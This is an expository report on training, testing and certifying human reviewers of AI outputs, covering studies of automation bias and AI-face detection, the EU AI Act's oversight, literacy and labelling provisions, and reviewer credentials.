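Even very short training can change people's verdicts, although a higher catch rate doesn't always mean greater skill. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) taught people to spot faces made by the image generator StyleGAN3. They tested ordinary participants and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

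The training took about five minutes. Participants saw generated faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each, and saw the flawed examples again. In the test, they looked at 80 real and 80 generated faces one at a time and said whether each was real.

| | Generated faces caught: untrained | Generated faces caught: trained | Sensitivity (d′): untrained | Sensitivity (d′): trained |
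|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Ordinary participants' catch rate rose by 20 points with training, but they still did no better than chance. The untrained group had done worse than chance because they found the generated faces more convincing than the real ones. Their average scores imply that they called roughly 46 per cent of real faces fake. After training, people called about half of the faces fake, whether they were real or not. The training had corrected the impression that generated faces looked more real and made people readier to say "fake", but it hadn't given them a usable skill. An employer who measured only the catch rate would have thought the course was a success.

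The super-recognisers became useful detectors with training. Judging by their scores, they caught many more generated faces than without it, while wrongly flagging about the same share of real ones.

Untrained super-recognisers, who have a talent for faces, were about as sensitive to fake faces as trained ordinary participants, and trained super-recognisers did best. The benefits agency might likewise get better results from training former welfare advisers than from hiring them without training or training people without that background, though spotting fake faces is a very different task from checking advice.

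Trained participants also took roughly twice as long over each face, and among the trained ordinary participants, slower people tended to do better. Just telling people to slow down might therefore have produced some of the gain. Gray and colleagues used different people for the trained and untrained groups and tested them immediately, so the experiment can't show how any individual changed or whether the effect lasted.

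In a second experiment, participants saw a real and a generated face together and had to pick the fake, so a greater readiness to say "fake" couldn't help them. Training still helped, but less. Trained super-recognisers were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for untrained ones. Among ordinary participants, the figures were 48 per cent with training and 42 per cent without. Gray and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results. One found a gain of about 10 points, while another tried three kinds of training and found that none worked significantly better than no training.

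### Teaching people where a model fails

A wrong savings limit in a written answer has no visible flaw to reveal it, so reviewers may get more help from knowing which questions an AI system tends to get wrong. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes an early attempt to teach this with examples. The researchers used a simulated AI so that they knew exactly where it failed and could check whether people had learnt this correctly. They also warned that someone could fake the AI's performance during teaching and train workers to rely on it when they shouldn't. An agency could cause the same problem by accident if it used practice answers from a week when the AI performed unusually well.

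Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried the idea with real models in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In one experiment, people decided whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light, with help from an AI system that was right about 79 per cent of the time. In each lesson, participants judged a photograph and then learnt whether they and the AI had been right. They also learnt what kind of scene it was (a clear highway at night, for example), how well people and the AI did on such scenes, and whether to rely on the AI there. At the end, they repeated any lesson they had got wrong.

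Participants who took the lessons were right 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.2 per cent for those who had the AI's help but no lessons. They also decided slightly faster, so they probably didn't do better just by being more careful.

It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method, without the descriptions of scenes. They scored 80.4 per cent, not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the descriptions made the difference, but the gap between 80.4 and 82.6 per cent is small enough to be due to chance.

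The lessons did not raise scores in a second experiment, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Participants scored 74.4 per cent with lessons and 75.0 per cent without. The researchers thought people might already have known when to distrust the model because its explanations sometimes included statements of uncertainty. People working alone scored 52.8 per cent, so even those who suspected the AI was wrong often couldn't have given the right answer.

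Stringham and colleagues therefore asked instead whether the lessons helped people predict when GPT-3.5 would fail. Predicting failure is closer to a reviewer's work, because a reviewer who suspects an answer can escalate it without knowing the right one. Twenty people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, then read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large.

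These results probably overstate the effect of the teaching. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and there was no comparison group to show how much people would have improved just by seeing the questions twice. The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied the descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. The benefits agency should therefore accompany each failure it teaches with similar-looking correct answers from the chatbot.

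Stringham and colleagues also found that a better model may leave less to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns of failure with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2 per cent. Both models are old now, but if the trend continues, lessons on known failures will become less useful as the remaining errors get rarer and more scattered. Some patterns might persist in a better model, for instance if the chatbot relies on an outdated official page.

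### Lectures and practice on wrong answers

General training about AI doesn't reliably stop people from following its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

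The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six patients, but the flawed recommendations contained planted errors in only three cases. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

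The 20-hour course may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial can't show whether they would have, because every physician in it had taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial in which all 60 physicians had received AI training. To measure a course's effect, researchers need to assign some people to take it and others to go without.

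In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They noticed that the chatbot had affected them, but apparently not whether it had helped. The study again had no comparison group, so it doesn't show what the lecture achieved.

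A lecture can explain automation bias, but it can't easily teach reviewers to notice when they are about to approve a wrong answer, because the answer looks fine to them at the time. When trainees practise on answers known to be wrong, they find out within seconds that they have approved one and see which check would have exposed it. The traffic-light experiment offers some support for this approach. All participants read a summary of the AI's accuracy, including its accuracy on different kinds of scene, and the lessons with examples still added about five points. But the lessons also gave people more information, so practice may not account for the whole gain.

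An agency could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning half of its recruits to a two-hour lecture and the other half to two hours of judging known-wrong answers mixed with sound ones, then testing both groups on new answers. It should compare how often each group rejects sound answers as well as how often it catches wrong ones, because studying other people's mistakes might simply make recruits more suspicious.

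Warnings at the moment of decision may help where a course has not. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI each assessed six cases, with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models' scores. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

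The trial can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light helped more. A traffic light based on other models may also stay green when those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. In experiments by Mozannar and colleagues, accuracy fell from 75.0 to 69.8 per cent when people were given on-screen advice about when to rely on GPT-3.5 but no lessons, though the evidence for a real effect was weak. An agency should therefore test a warning on its own reviewers before using it in place of training.

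### Judging before seeing the answer

Some researchers propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ghanem gives a statistical reason. A fault reaches the public only if the AI system makes it and the reviewer then misses it. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the chance of both would be the product of their separate rates. In practice, the same questions are often hard for both, which adds a term that statisticians call the covariance:

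chance that a fault gets through = average fault rate × average miss rate + covariance

Suppose 100 of the agency's 1,000 questions are hard. The chatbot gets 11 of these wrong, and a reviewer would miss 60 per cent of those faults. It gets nine of the 900 easy questions wrong, and the reviewer would miss 10 per cent of those. The expected number of missed faults is therefore 7.5 out of 20. Using the reviewer's average miss rate over all 1,000 questions, which is 15 per cent, would give an estimate of three. That is too low because 11 of the 20 faults are in the hard questions, which make up only a tenth of the total.

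Reading the chatbot's answer first can strengthen the link between its omissions and the reviewer's, because the reviewer may not think of anything the chatbot left out. Listing what the answer needs before reading it should weaken the link but won't remove it, because a reviewer who doesn't know about a closing date won't list it.

People who form a view before seeing an AI's suggestions can still abandon it. In the study by Hayden and colleagues, all the students ranked the diagnoses before they consulted the chatbot, and 26 of them still became less accurate. They might have done worse without that first ranking, but the study had no comparison group that saw the chatbot's suggestions first.

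The record is useful even when the reviewer changes their mind. The agency could ask anyone who drops an item from their list to cite the source that persuaded them. After a few hundred answers, it could see how often each reviewer moved towards the chatbot's view and how often that was a mistake.

At two minutes each, lists for the whole queue would take about 33 hours. The agency could instead require them during training, for a random tenth of live answers, and for topics where the chatbot often leaves things out. Reviewers should have to submit the list before they can open the answer, because otherwise a busy person will be tempted to copy from it.

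### How long training lasts

People can retain what they learn for several months. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5 (2026)*, a study of training to detect deepfake faces, tested participants immediately after training and again five months later. Average accuracy changed little between the two tests and generally stayed above its pre-training level. The largest fall was from 76.3 to 69.0 per cent, for one kind of training on faces from StyleGAN2, the predecessor of the generator that Gray and colleagues used. The largest rise was from 79.8 to 86.2 per cent, on faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5.

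The researchers also included some new images in the five-month test and treated the results as tentative evidence that the training carried over to them. But their main comparison was between each participant's two scores on faces from the same generator, so it shows that people remembered how to spot that generator's faces, not that they could spot those from a later one.

How people learn might affect how much they remember. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples (2026)* reports an experiment in which people learnt the rules a robot uses to choose its actions. Those who studied mistaken examples, or had to explain the rules to themselves, did slightly better on a delayed test than on an immediate one, while a comparison group did slightly worse. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The results give an agency a reason to try having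 trainees explain why an answer is wrong, but they don't show that it will work.

A change of model may be a bigger problem than forgetting. In the study by Russell and colleagues, one expert reader began to miss most AI-written articles when they came from a newer model. Gray and colleagues think their participants did worse than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces than StyleGAN2. If a chatbot changes in February, reviewers who train once a year could wait ten months for a refresher that covers the change. A refresher may also waste a day if the rules and the chatbot haven't changed and the reviewer's seeded scores are steady.

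Some of what the course teaches should stay useful longer than the rest. Knowing that the chatbot tends to quote old rates in April helps only until engineers fix the fault, while opening the source and listing what a complete answer needs help with any version. The agency could check this by comparing reviewers trained on the old version with recruits when both review the new one. If the experienced reviewers catch omissions well but miss new kinds of wrong figure, they need only a lesson on the new version's failures.

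### What employers disclose about training and support

Companies' statements about training are evidence of what they provide, but not that it works. OpenAI calls the people who review flagged conversations trained staff, and its advert for a content analyst mentions calibration loops. Outsiders cannot tell from either statement how many dangerous conversations those staff recognise. The Government of British Columbia has published its guidance, but the page has no figures on whether people who follow it catch more errors.

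A useful disclosure would include the length of the course, how much of it is practice, how often reviewers get feedback and which languages they work in. The benefits agency might say that its reviewers complete 39 hours of training, including 10 hours of practice with feedback, and pass the final test in each language they review. "Trained in English and Polish" would be less clear, because it could describe someone who passed the test only in English but also speaks Polish. That reviewer might spot a wrong figure in either language but miss a misleading phrase in the one they know less well.

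A course can also be long and still train people poorly. The Project Lily contractor who complained of changing and contradictory guidelines could have spent a week learning rules that no longer applied. To show that its course works, the agency would have to publish catch rates and false rejection rates for trained reviewers and for a comparable group still waiting to start. It could do this at little extra cost by randomly splitting recruits into two groups, training them a week apart, and testing everyone before the second group starts.

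Reviewers may also need psychological support. People who write to a benefits chatbot may mention hunger, violence at home or thoughts of suicide, and OpenAI's reviewers have to decide whether a user might kill someone. Before they accept the job, trainees should know what they are likely to read. The course should teach them exactly whom to contact when someone is in danger, so that they don't go home wondering whether they should have done more.

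Once reviewers start work, the agency could rotate the most distressing cases among them, let them take a break after such a case without missing a speed target, and pay for a counsellor who doesn't report to their manager. It should judge these measures by confidential surveys, sick leave and resignations, since good support is worth having even if the catch rate stays the same. The number of reviewers who see the counsellor is hard to interpret, because a low figure could mean that they are coping well or that they don't trust the service.

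## What the law requires of human reviewers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires some employers to use competent reviewers, but it doesn't set a syllabus, a pass mark or a catch rate. An agency in the EU could therefore comply without running anything like the 39-hour course.

The Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system and sell it or put it into use under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system in their work. The benefits agency would be a deployer if it bought its chatbot, and both if it built the chatbot itself. Four provisions matter most for reviewers. Their current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act showing this summer's changes.

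| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures to support the AI literacy of people who operate or use AI systems for them | Current wording in force since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 50(4) | Deployers | A label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |
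| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 |

The December 2027 date covers systems used in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those areas include employment, education and access to essential services. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU laws, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026).

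### Which systems count as high-risk

If the agency were in the EU, its chatbot would probably not be high-risk while it only explained the rules, but it probably would be if the agency intended it to assess whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Mondaq reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so an agency couldn't avoid the rules by having a caseworker approve every assessment.

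The agency could also take on more duties than it expects. An organisation that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose becomes a provider, even if it had no part in developing it, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). It would then have to make sure that people can oversee the system, as well as find people to do so.

### What overseers must be able to do

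Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
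- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

This list overlaps with the seven abilities that make up competence in reviewing. It includes knowledge of how the system fails and the power to overrule it, but leaves out knowledge of the subject, the habit of opening sources and the judgement to escalate a case. For example, a caseworker could fully understand the system's limitations without knowing the savings limit.

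Article 14's wording on automation bias is weak, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, even physicians with AI training did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. A provider could arguably satisfy this part of the article with an on-screen warning, even if it changed no one's verdicts.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. It lists competence and training separately, so a certificate of attendance shouldn't be enough for someone who still can't do the job. The allegations in the Tumbler Ridge case suggest that authority matters too.

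The Act doesn't explain what competence means. Article 3 defines about 70 terms, including "AI literacy", but not "competence" or "human oversight". Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures, so a provider could use those instructions to specify what overseers need to know. Otherwise, Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

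Before public bodies first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, Article 27 also requires them to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, describe how human oversight will work and notify the regulator of the results. An agency could meet the oversight requirement by describing who checks the system's outputs and when, without reporting how many errors those people catch.

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for managing data, including labelling it, but does not specify what annotators must know.

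### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The benefit of having two people check each match depends on how independent they are. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong. Each checker mistakenly confirms 10 per cent of the wrong matches and rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. One checker would confirm ten wrong matches. If two checkers made their mistakes independently, both would confirm only about one, but between them they would block about 88 right matches, compared with 45 for one checker. That is probably a good trade when confirming a wrong match could lead to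 a wrongful arrest.

If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and copies it, all ten wrong matches get through. Even if the two work separately and conscientiously, their errors may not be independent, because a man who looks very like his brother may fool them both.

National or EU lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas could do great harm. When police search recorded material, Article 26(10) still forbids decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, but an officer could satisfy that rule with other evidence and no second checker.

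### AI literacy after the July 2026 amendment

Article 4 covers far more people than the high-risk rules because it applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. It used to require them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff. The new text adds that they needn't guarantee any particular level in any individual.

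The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change and gives the reasons for it. Lawmakers had heard that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation, and concluded that it burdened smaller firms in particular. The Commission and national governments must now help, for instance by providing training opportunities and information. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

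The AI literacy duty is weaker but still binding. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model, so an employer has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a result. An agency would probably be in breach if it gave its reviewers no help with AI literacy, but probably not if it ran a sensible course and a reviewer still trusted every answer afterwards.

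A high level of AI literacy, as the Act defines it, is not enough to make someone a good reviewer. The definition covers the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It leaves out knowledge of the subject under review, which the generalist in the warfarin example lacked.

The amendment did not soften Article 26(2). From December 2027, if a deployer's overseer can't do the job, it won't be a good defence that Article 4 doesn't guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy, because Article 26(2) separately requires the overseer to be competent.

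### When human review removes the need for a label

Adding a reviewer never takes a system out of the high-risk category, but human review can exempt a deployer from the labelling duty in Article 50(4). Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

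The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which texts are covered. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and consumer safety. A weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media is covered, but a fantasy novel is not. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it is also not covered, because nobody has published it.

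By the same reasoning, Article 50(4) does not cover the 1,000 answers in the benefits queue, since each goes to one person. If the agency posted the 30 most useful answers on its website, the rule would apply to those.

Paragraphs 134 to 136 of the guidelines describe reviewing more fully than Article 26(2) does. Paragraph 134 describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by one or more people with "relevant knowledge and professional judgement" about the subject. They must at least check the facts. The alternative is editorial control, in which a responsible editor or organisation exercises real authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of the information and the trustworthiness of the sources. The description of editorial control doesn't mention subject knowledge, so an experienced editor might qualify without being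 an expert in benefits.

Paragraph 135 rules out checks that don't engage with the substance, such as correcting spelling or grammar, automated review and cursory approval. An editorial policy isn't enough either if nobody applies it to the text. Under paragraph 136, the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after a person has signed off on the text.

Editorial responsibility is a separate condition. A person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find. The responsible party doesn't have to be the reviewer. In one of the guidelines' examples, colleagues review an academic blog, and the research centre that runs it holds editorial responsibility.

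The examples suggest that the standard of knowledge isn't very high. A public official may approve AI-written safety warnings, and compliance staff may review a listed company's sustainability report. The guidelines don't require a licence, a test score or a particular course.

Deployers who omit a required label risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to help demonstrate compliance, and those who don't may get more requests for information. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

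### A borderline case

Suppose the agency's chatbot drafts a web page about a winter heating grant. A former welfare adviser spends four minutes reviewing it. She confirms the income limit and the age rule against the official source and approves the page unchanged, without noticing that it leaves out the closing date. The agency accepts editorial responsibility and publishes the page without a label.

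The exception probably applies. The adviser knows the subject, read the page for its substance and checked the facts, and the guidelines don't set a minimum review time. A regulator could reply that fact-checking is only the minimum, and that professional judgement should have led her to ask whether the page was complete. But the exception seems to depend on how she reviewed the page rather than on whether she caught the error. Even good reviewers miss some errors, so nobody could rely on the exception if a single missed error voided it. Some claimants may miss the deadline because of a page that the agency had no duty to label.

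Small changes to the case could alter the result:

| Change | Does the exception still apply? |
|---|---|
| A colleague who knows nothing about benefits makes the same checks | Doubtful as human review, though it may count as editorial control if the colleague has real authority over the text |
| The adviser reads the page but checks none of its facts | Probably not |
| She corrects the grammar and approves the page | No |
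| A critique tool passes the page, and she approves it for that reason | No |
| Software rewrites the page in simpler language after she approves it | Not until a person reviews the new version |
| Software translates the approved page into Polish | Not for the Polish page, unless a person reviews the translation |
| The agency reviews one page in ten and publishes all ten | Only for the page that someone reviewed |

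The rule about later changes could affect even a careful agency, because many websites now shorten or translate text automatically, which can turn "you may qualify" into "you qualify". The simplest remedy is to put human review last. A correction that leaves the meaning alone, such as a fixed comma, probably doesn't matter. The first sentence of paragraph 136 covers content that AI modifies after sign-off, but the second refers to "substantive" intervention.

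Cursory approval will be harder to prove than a late rewrite. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. The records would look the same whether a reviewer had read each change closely or only clicked a button. An agency that wants to rely on the exception should therefore record which version the reviewer saw, which sources they opened and what they changed. If they left a page unchanged, the list of sources may be the only evidence that they did more than approve it.

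An agency can also label the page as AI-generated and skip the review. That satisfies Article 50(4), but the label doesn't protect a reader who acts on a wrong income limit.

### Standards and guidance still in preparation

A technical standard could supply some of the detail that Articles 14 and 26 leave out. A standard becomes harmonised once the EU lists it in its Official Journal, and anyone who follows it is then presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, according to Data Protection Report. In May 2026 most of the standards planned for the AI Act were still in preparation, and this delay was one reason lawmakers revised the Act.

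The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, so reviewers' employers don't yet have a harmonised standard to follow. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with public consultation open until 7 October.

Its table of contents includes overload, reaction time, training material, and the means to disregard, override or reverse an output, with separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it. If the final standard required providers to plant errors and measure how often people caught them, it would go well beyond the awareness mentioned in Article 14. The only clause with reviewers' competency in its title is in the part on remote biometric identification, next to one on keeping reviewers independent. Those two clauses could help settle what "separately verified" means,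 but they may do little for someone who checks benefits assessments.

The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards arrive. The agency planned to update it after this year's amendments. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, which is for organisations of all types, was in its final production steps in June 2026. Following it wouldn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

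The most specific advice on training comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) covers systems that make or recommend decisions about people. It includes mandatory training for new users on what the system can and can't do, exercises based on known failures, and material on ethical decisions and automation bias. The exercises are close to practice on wrong answers, which seems more promising than a lecture. But an institution could do all of this without finding out whether its trainees had become any better at catching errors.

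### A person, a trained person, a tested person or a proven result

Rules on human review can require employers to appoint a reviewer, ensure that the reviewer is trained, test the reviewer, or show that the review works. An employer can meet a training requirement by showing that the reviewer has suitable knowledge or has taken a course. A test scores the reviewer on outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. Showing that the review works would require evidence from live work, for example that the reviewer catches more than a certain share of errors without rejecting too many good outputs.

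| What the rule demands | Examples |
|---|---|
| A person | Laws that require human involvement in AI-driven decisions without specifying what the person must know |
| A trained person | Articles 14(5) and 26(2) of the AI Act; the EDPS checklist; the Commission's description of human review, which requires knowledge but no particular training |
| A tested person | None of these rules so far, though the final European standard might |
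| A proven result | None of these rules, for reviewers |

Several countries already require some human involvement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, and describes their requirements as similar to the AI Act's but less specific. Some of these requirements may demand more than a person's presence, so they may not all belong in the first row.

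Article 4 of the AI Act doesn't fit the table neatly. It requires employers to support people's learning, but an employer can comply even if some people learn very little. Article 26(2) is stronger than its place in the second row suggests, because it requires competence as well as training. But a regulator who doubts a reviewer's competence has no agreed test to apply.

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which might be read as demanding a result. A provider could test for that result by giving 30 trained people the system's real screen and 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong. If hardly anyone caught the errors in the time available, it would be hard to argue that people could oversee the system effectively. The Act doesn't prescribe a trial like this, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that the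 requirement is hard to check with traditional compliance testing.

Article 15 of the Act requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy in a high-risk system and to declare it in the instructions for use. Suppose a provider declares that its system assesses 98 per cent of claims correctly, and an agency relies on caseworkers to catch the errors in the other 2 per cent. Nobody has to find out, let alone publish, how many of those errors the caseworkers catch.

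### Whether the law should define competence

There is good reason not to define competence in the Act, since reviewing jobs differ too much for one list of qualifications. Requiring a medical degree might suit radiologists who check head scans, but it would exclude most people who monitor their own insulin pumps.

A detailed definition would also go out of date quickly. In a study by Russell and colleagues, one reader caught nearly all AI-written articles until a new model appeared, then caught 17 per cent. A list of known failures from 2024 would be a poor guide to today's systems, and changing legislation takes far longer than updating a course.

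A legal pass mark would be unfair to competent reviewers who fail by chance, as some would on a test with only 50 faults. Specialists may also disagree about the right verdict on tone or completeness. The cost of a test designed for a hospital could overwhelm a charity with three reviewers, and lawmakers softened Article 4 partly to reduce the burden on smaller organisations.

The first objection to a standard of "necessary competence" is that employers can't tell how much training is enough. One agency may require 39 hours of training and a final test, while another requires only a one-hour video. The second agency spends much less and has little reason to change unless a regulator intervenes.

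Without a definition of competence, employers may also be tempted to rely on job titles, which are poor evidence of skill. The radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues differed widely in their catch rates, yet an employer could describe them all as competent.

People affected by a decision can also have trouble proving that the law was broken. Suppose a claimant loses a benefit after a caseworker approves a wrong assessment. To show that the agency broke Article 26(2), the claimant would need evidence that the caseworker wasn't competent, which may not exist if nobody ever tested the caseworker. One mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, since excellent reviewers also make mistakes.

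Regulators also can't assume that putting a person in charge solves the problem. The EDPS's *Human oversight* (2025) treats as flawed the assumption that automation doesn't influence human judgement. If a machine's suggestion can sway even a knowledgeable reviewer, an employer needs to know how that reviewer performs when they can see the suggestion.

The arguments for flexibility are convincing against a single definition of competence or a single pass mark, but much less so against compulsory testing. The Act's treatment of machine accuracy suggests a compromise. Lawmakers didn't set one level of accuracy for every high-risk system, but they required providers to declare each system's accuracy. They could likewise let deployers define competence for each job, but require them to write the definition down, test reviewers against it and report both the catch rate and the false rejection rate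 to the regulator.

Some deployers would write easy tests, so regulators would need to inspect the test items as well as the scores. Reporting results for a team would protect individual reviewers and give a more reliable estimate than one person's 50 answers. Providers could supply test items with each new version of a system, since they should know its common failures better than anyone. The charity with three reviewers would then only need to add a few cases from its own work and set aside an afternoon for the test.

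## Qualification, certification and accreditation of reviewers

EU law largely leaves employers to decide who is competent to review AI outputs. So a claimant who is told that a "qualified" or "accredited" reviewer checked an answer learns little without knowing who judged the reviewer competent and what they tested.

### Five kinds of credential

At least five different credentials can lie behind such a claim.

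| Credential | Who issues it | What it means | What the issuer risks if the reviewer is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course certificate | A training provider | The person attended a course and may have passed a test | Its reputation |
| Qualification | The employer | The employer has decided that the person may do a particular task | Complaints, compensation and the cost of correcting mistakes |
| Certification | An independent certifier | The person has met a published standard | Its reputation and perhaps its accreditation |
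| Accreditation | A body that assesses certifiers | The certifier is fit to certify people | Its reputation, if it overlooks a careless certifier |
| Licence | A government or professional regulator | The law allows the person to do the work | Public and political blame |

The claimant bears part of the risk in every case. Suppose a reviewer approves an answer that leaves out the closing date for a £300 grant, and the claimant applies too late. The claimant can complain to the agency, which may have to pay. A training provider or certifier would probably pay nothing, though this depends on contracts and national law, so it has less to lose than the agency from passing a weak candidate. But the agency may also be tempted to pass weak candidates, because it needs people to clear the queue. A licence puts more of the risk on the reviewer, who could lose the right to do the job anywhere.

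Certifiers have an international standard, ISO/IEC 17024, *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons*, which came out in a new edition in March 2026. It defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". A certifier needs a scheme, which specifies the competence that a job requires and how to assess it. The standard doesn't specify what a reviewer of chatbot answers should be able to do, so somebody would have to write a scheme for that job. The exam could be written, oral, practical or based on observation. A certifier could therefore offer reviewers a multiple-choice exam that doesn't require them to review any answers.

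A certified person must keep meeting the requirements, and the standard has separate clauses on recertification and on suspending or withdrawing a certificate. It defines "qualification" as demonstrated education, training or work experience, which differs from how many employers use the word. By that definition, a former welfare adviser is qualified before reviewing any AI answers.

An accreditation body assesses the organisation that certifies people, rather than the people themselves. The Irish National Accreditation Board's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment* mentions welders, gas fitters and data protection officers as people whose competence an organisation might want to certify. Strictly speaking, an "accredited reviewer" is a reviewer with a certificate from an accredited certifier.

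ISO/IEC also cautions that certification doesn't suit every job, and that posts in public services or government may still need alternatives. The benefits agency's reviewers hold such posts.

### China's standard for annotators

China has a standard that sets out in some detail how employers should train and examine annotators. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks it as a recommended standard, so firms don't have to follow it unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, along with universities and police research centres.

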